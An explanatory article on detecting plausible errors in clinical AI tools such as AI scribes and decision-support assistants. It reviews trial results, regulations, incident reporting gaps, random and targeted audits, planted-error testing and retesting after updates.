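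Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Only about 39% of patients answered a phone call eight days after the visit. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to quality, because those who had received an unsuitable drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been pleased to get a medicine they didn't need, so a clinic that relies on complaints could miss such errors.

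Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them in the AI group. Reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases the tool had failed to prevent an error, including a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### The randomised follow-up

A registered trial at 16 Penda clinics then tested whether fewer documented errors meant better results for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report enrolling 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers from April to July 2025. About half of the officers had the assistant. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

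Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment was sensible because the groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. But the lower odds appeared only after adjustment and could be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that patients did better with AI.

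Experts again judged the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts found only 28% of these decisions justified. This suggests that clinicians often ignored good advice. The review did not cover green ticks, so it can't show which dangers the tool overlooked.

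The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe because independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to it. The discussion qualifies this, stating that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. If the tool caused no serious harm among the 4,693 patients, the upper limit on the rate of such harm is about 1 in 1,560 by the rule of three, assuming the reviewers recognised every case. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

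Together, the two studies provide good evidence that the assistant improved the recorded quality of care at Penda. They don't show that patients recovered more often, and a hospital with more senior staff or different software can't assume it would see either benefit.

### What rules and standards require

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that the risk of automation bias is greater when a decision is urgent. Its January 2026 revision is more lenient towards tools that give a single recommendation when only one is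 clinically appropriate, but exempt tools must still allow independent review.

This condition covers what a clinician can review, but it doesn't require evidence that clinicians find the errors when they do. After release, FDA reporting requirements don't apply to exempt software. For regulated devices, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. An error that nobody recognises won't appear in those reports.

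The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias more directly. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. After release, developers must monitor the system's performance, and hospitals must monitor how it works and keep its logs.

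An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the meantime, the EU's existing rules for medical devices apply, including those on surveillance after release.

England has two clinical risk standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinician responsible for safety. After release, manufacturers and hospitals must also review incidents and reassess the risks when the software changes.

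Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should publish about a study and create no duties after a tool is released. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early evaluations in live care, and its reporting items include errors, harms and how users responded to the tool's advice. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed DECIDE-AI in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, an evaluation at two public health facilities in Kenya. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and its reporting items include any analysis of the tool's errors.

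None of these rules, standards or guidelines specifically requires a test with planted errors, but a hospital can demand one. If its hazard log lists "a clinician checks the output" as the safeguard against a wrong dose, the hospital can ask the vendor how many planted wrong doses clinicians caught in testing.

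## How are plausible errors found once a tool is in use?

Hospitals usually learn about safety problems from incident reports, and the errors people are most likely to miss are the least likely to be reported. An AI scribe that produces garbled text will probably prompt complaints on its first day, but one that occasionally drops an allergy may prompt none for years because the doctors who sign the notes believe them.

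The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which collects incident reports in Pennsylvania, gives an example that didn't involve AI. A nurse realised that her pager was no longer receiving heart monitor alarms. Pagers had failed throughout the hospital, but no other unit had reported the fault because nobody else had noticed it.

### What incident databases capture

The Authority also searched a limited sample of its reports for cases involving AI. In most of them, AI had detected or prevented a problem, such as a finding that a person had missed on a scan. Very few listed AI as a cause. Facilities in the state filed 326,672 reports in 2025 (Patient Safety Authority, 2026), but staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may follow a wrong recommendation that nobody identifies until much later.

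Hospitals also miss harm that has already happened. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals had recorded harm that the office had found among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events, and 49% of these were missing from their reporting and surveillance systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. Hospitals described 20% as hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

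Even fewer events reach outside databases. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 captured events they were required to report externally. These figures cover harm of every kind, and an AI error that has not yet hurt anyone is presumably even harder to detect.

The FDA's database of device problems has similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010–2023 to 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. These products may have had more faults, more users or manufacturers that were more conscientious about reporting. We can't tell which from the database, because it doesn't record how often people use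 each device. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a low number of reports that a device is safe.

### Complaints, acceptance and edits

Few complaints may mean that a tool is safe or that its users can't recognise its errors. At Penda Health, patients who had received an unsuitable drug were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere. A high acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, because the rate would also be high if clinicians accepted every output, right or wrong.

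Edits are hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. According to the vendor's figures for 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

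The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words in 21 notes but found no problems in any of the 26 notes they rated for quality, so they were probably rewriting for style. A doctor who changes 2% of the words may have received excellent drafts or may have barely read them.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time, because a change could be an early sign that physicians are checking less carefully. This is sensible, and the data are easy to collect, but a clinic would still have to investigate the cause of any change. For example, the share of unedited notes might double after an update because the notes improved or because doctors stopped reading them.

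Overall quality ratings can also hide a loss of accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports an outpatient trial in which AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes scored 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). With only 18 pairs of notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the total score would also have hidden a larger difference.

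### Random audits

In a random audit, a computer selects outputs from everything the tool has produced, and reviewers check them whether or not anyone has complained. For an AI scribe, a reviewer who did not write the note compares it with the recording, so the clinic has to keep recordings until the review is done, with patients' consent. For a tool that gives recommendations, the reviewer should read the chart and write down their own recommendation before seeing the tool's.

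The reviewer should check both the draft and the signed note, because this shows how often clinicians miss errors in real work, which no simulation can measure. For example, if the drafts contain 30 major errors and 18 remain in the signed notes, clinicians missed 60% of them.

In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) audited drafts of discharge summaries at a 290-bed hospital in Kyoto. A commercial AI service drafted the summaries from patients' records, and therapists corrected them. The two researchers, both physical therapists, independently compared every statement in 11 randomly selected drafts with the original records. They used the error categories that Asgari and colleagues had applied to scribe notes.

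| Type of error | Number | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual hallucination | 12 | 5 |
| Fabrication | 6 | 5 |
| Causality error | 1 | 0 |
| Negation | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 11 drafts contained at least one error, and 10 of the 19 hallucinations were major. The contextual errors were typically old information presented as current, such as an earlier score for how much help a patient needed. A therapist could easily believe such a score because it had once been right. The fabrications included illnesses the patient didn't have.

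Because the audit covered only 11 drafts, the share containing an error could be anywhere from about 48% to 98% (95% confidence interval). The finding that five of six fabrications were major is equally uncertain. The audit also looked at drafts before correction, so it doesn't show how many errors reached the final summaries. The median time per summary, including checking, fell from 23 to 10 minutes, but nobody measured how well the therapists checked.

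The low number of omissions may partly reflect the method. Reviewers can find false statements by checking each statement in the draft, but they have to start from the record to find what the draft left out, so a good audit includes both checks.

### Recent audits of AI scribes

At Davis, each physician rated drafts of their own notes, usually on the day of the visit. They rated 356 of the 7,545 notes in the pilot. Of those 356, they found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5% and at least one error with a risk of serious harm in 5.3%. In one draft, the instructions for a patient with ankle pain included starting aspirin, which was not part of the plan. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, so this method is quick enough for almost any clinic. But a physician who overlooks a missing symptom when reading the draft will probably overlook it when rating the draft, so the true error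 rates could be higher.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also relied on clinicians to audit random samples of their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the models are proprietary. Errors are hard to explain when the model is proprietary, but an outside reviewer can compare a note with a recording without access to the model.

Public auditors have also started to examine AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province had approved 20 products for doctors to buy. Each vendor had submitted notes for the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals had evaluated the notes. All 20 products made errors. Nine invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at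 least one note. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and one drug name that is hard to hear might explain all 12 wrong drugs. The results could also overstate the products' accuracy, because vendors produced the notes unobserved and could have run the recordings several times. Some doctors objected that the tests dated from 2024 and left out the doctor's own review. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would record who signed each note, but a doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

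The auditor's findings reached an international AI incident monitor. The entry, OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), cites the auditor's report, not a report from a doctor who had noticed a wrong note.

### Targeted audits and second models

Many notes in a random sample contain little that could hurt anyone. A targeted audit focuses on drugs, doses, allergies and negations, where a single wrong word can change treatment. Software can find notes that contain a new prescription or phrases such as "no known" and "denies", and a reviewer checks only those details. To find omissions, the software can search the transcripts for words such as "allergic" and list the visits where the note doesn't mention an allergy.

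The reviewer should listen to the audio where a transcript looks doubtful, because speech recognition makes mistakes too. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors using a scribe in Dutch report that it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which anyone would notice. A more plausible error was the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after the patient had described earlier cancer treatment.

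Reviewers can also use what they know about how a scribe works to decide which visits to check. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists errors such as attributing a statement to the wrong speaker and keeping a statement that was later corrected. If a patient says she takes 50 mg and then corrects herself to 25 mg, the note may still list 50 mg. Reviewers can look for visits where a third person was in the room or where the transcript contains two doses of the same drug.

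A second model can compare every note with its transcript and flag possible errors for a clinician. The clinic also has to audit some unflagged notes, as in testing before release. A sudden rise in flags can be a useful warning if the second model hasn't changed.

### Working backwards from later events

Some errors can be found only from what happens after the visit. A clinic can list patients whose diagnosis changed within a month, who returned within three days, or whose doctor stopped a new drug early. Reviewers then check the AI output from the original visit. In the penicillin example, a later note that adds the allergy would lead them to the earlier note that omitted it.

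Babic and colleagues describe a report in the FDA's database about a patient who received a negative result from a heart-flow analysis in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan. Without the chest pain, the case might never have been reported.

Patients return for many reasons, so reviewers should also examine similar patients who didn't return, without knowing which group each belongs to. If the tool's output was wrong equally often in both groups, the returns are weak evidence against it. The method is slow, and it misses both patients who go to another hospital and wrong diagnoses that nobody corrects. It works best for errors with quick, visible effects.

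### Planting errors in live work

Airports can measure whether screeners catch rare dangers by using threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the machine immediately shows a message and records the result.

The fictional threat images used to test aviation security screeners have to be convincing. In *Test and Evaluation Plan*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned an experiment for the US aviation authority to compare screeners' performance on fictional and real threats. In the UK, where regulations cover these tests, QinetiQ reviews the image libraries on behalf of the authorities (*Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*).

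*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides a medical precedent as well. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers there than in a session where cancers were common. This supports the earlier concern about experiments in which many outputs are wrong.

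Planting errors is riskier in a clinic than at an airport. The false weapon disappears from the screen, but a false dose could stay in a chart and reach a patient. Shared queues, such as scans or patient messages, are the easiest place to start because a hospital can insert an entirely fictional case. With a scribe, the doctor would immediately recognise a patient she had never seen, so the error has to go into the draft from a real visit. A hospital that tries this needs strict safeguards:

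- A safety committee and an ethics board approve the plan. Staff know that tests take place, but not when.
- Clinicians check that each planted error is realistic and that the record contains enough information to detect it.
- The error appears only after the visit, in a draft that no prescription, order or bill depends on and that no colleague or patient can open.
- When the doctor tries to sign, the software reveals the error and restores the correct text before it files anything. If the doctor hasn't signed within an hour, or urgently needs the note, it does so automatically.
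- A named person can stop all tests at once and confirms every day that no planted text remains.
- Managers use the results to improve the tool and the checking process, not to punish individuals.

The last rule also has a statistical reason. Airport screeners need about 100 test images each before their individual scores become reliable. If 50 clinicians each received two planted errors a month, the clinic would have 100 results after one month, enough to estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, but each clinician would have only 24 after a year. If the software can't guarantee that it removes every planted error, the hospital should use a simulation instead.

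### A clinic with 10,000 notes a month

Suppose a clinic's scribe writes 10,000 notes a month and the clinic checks a random 300 against the recordings. The table shows the chance of finding at least one example of an error, assuming reviewers recognise it.

| Notes with the error | Affected notes a month | Chance of finding it in one month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% | Over 99% |
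| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3% | About 30% |

If the 300 notes contain no major error, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 1%, or 100 notes a month.

A targeted audit can be much better at finding a known danger. Suppose ten notes a month contain a dangerous dose, and all ten are among the 2,000 notes with a new or changed prescription. Checking only the doses in 500 of those 2,000 notes gives a 94% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If a full comparison takes 15 minutes and a dose check takes two, the two audits together would take about 92 hours a month, or more than half of one person's working time.

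A second model could help find errors that don't involve doses. If 200 of the 10,000 notes contain a major error, and the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it flags 1,140 notes. A reviewer who reads 300 of the flagged notes would find about 42 errors, compared with about 6 in 300 random notes. Only the random audit could find the 40 errors that the model missed, and it might miss them too.

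The clinic also needs a rule for when to act. If it accepts major errors in 2% of drafts, it should expect 6 in each monthly sample. At that rate, 12 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 50, so the clinic could pause the scribe when a sample contains at least 12. But if an update doubled the true rate to 4%, only about half of the monthly samples would reach 12. The clinic would take nearly two months on average to notice, and by then the scribe would have produced almost 800 drafts with major errors.

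### Retesting after a change

Monthly audits are slow to catch errors, so a clinic should test a new version before it replaces the old one. Like a new model, a reworded prompt, a different microphone or a new layout in the record system can introduce errors and is a reason to retest. Performance may also drift without any change to the software. Babic and colleagues distinguish a change in the mix of patients (covariate shift) from a change in how patients' characteristics relate to the condition the tool predicts (concept drift).

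A clinic may not know that its tool has changed. Nakano and Imura could not find out which model their vendor was using. They had also rewritten their prompt several times to suppress recurring errors but hadn't systematically kept the earlier versions, so they couldn't compare them. A contract should require notice of every change and a version number on each output, and should let the clinic return to the previous version. Running some test cases every week can reveal unannounced changes.

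Retesting relies mainly on a private set of cases with agreed answers, including the cases behind every serious error found in earlier audits. The clinic should run the cases itself, unlike in Ontario's approval process, and forbid the vendor to train on them. It can add new cases every few months but should keep a core set unchanged so that results remain comparable.

Reviewers then compare the versions case by case, because an update can introduce new errors without raising the total. Suppose the old version makes a major error in 12 of 400 cases and the new one in 11. If only 4 cases are on both lists, the update has fixed 8 cases and broken 7. Reviewers run both versions several times to see which differences are random. If the new version repeatedly confuses two drug names in the 7 new failures, the clinic should reject it even though its total is lower.

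The clinic should also set criteria for withdrawing the tool before it goes live, while nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Reasonable criteria would be a serious injury that the tool may have contributed to, a dangerous error that recurs under the same conditions, or an audit result above the limit. If only one function is affected, such as medication lists, the clinic could turn off just that function, provided it can be separated from the rest.

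Switching off the tool doesn't correct the notes it has already written. If an AI scribe has been confusing two drugs since an update in March, the clinic has to search every note since then for both names, check the matches against the recordings and contact patients whose treatment may be wrong. It can do this only if it has kept the recordings and knows which version of the scribe wrote each note.
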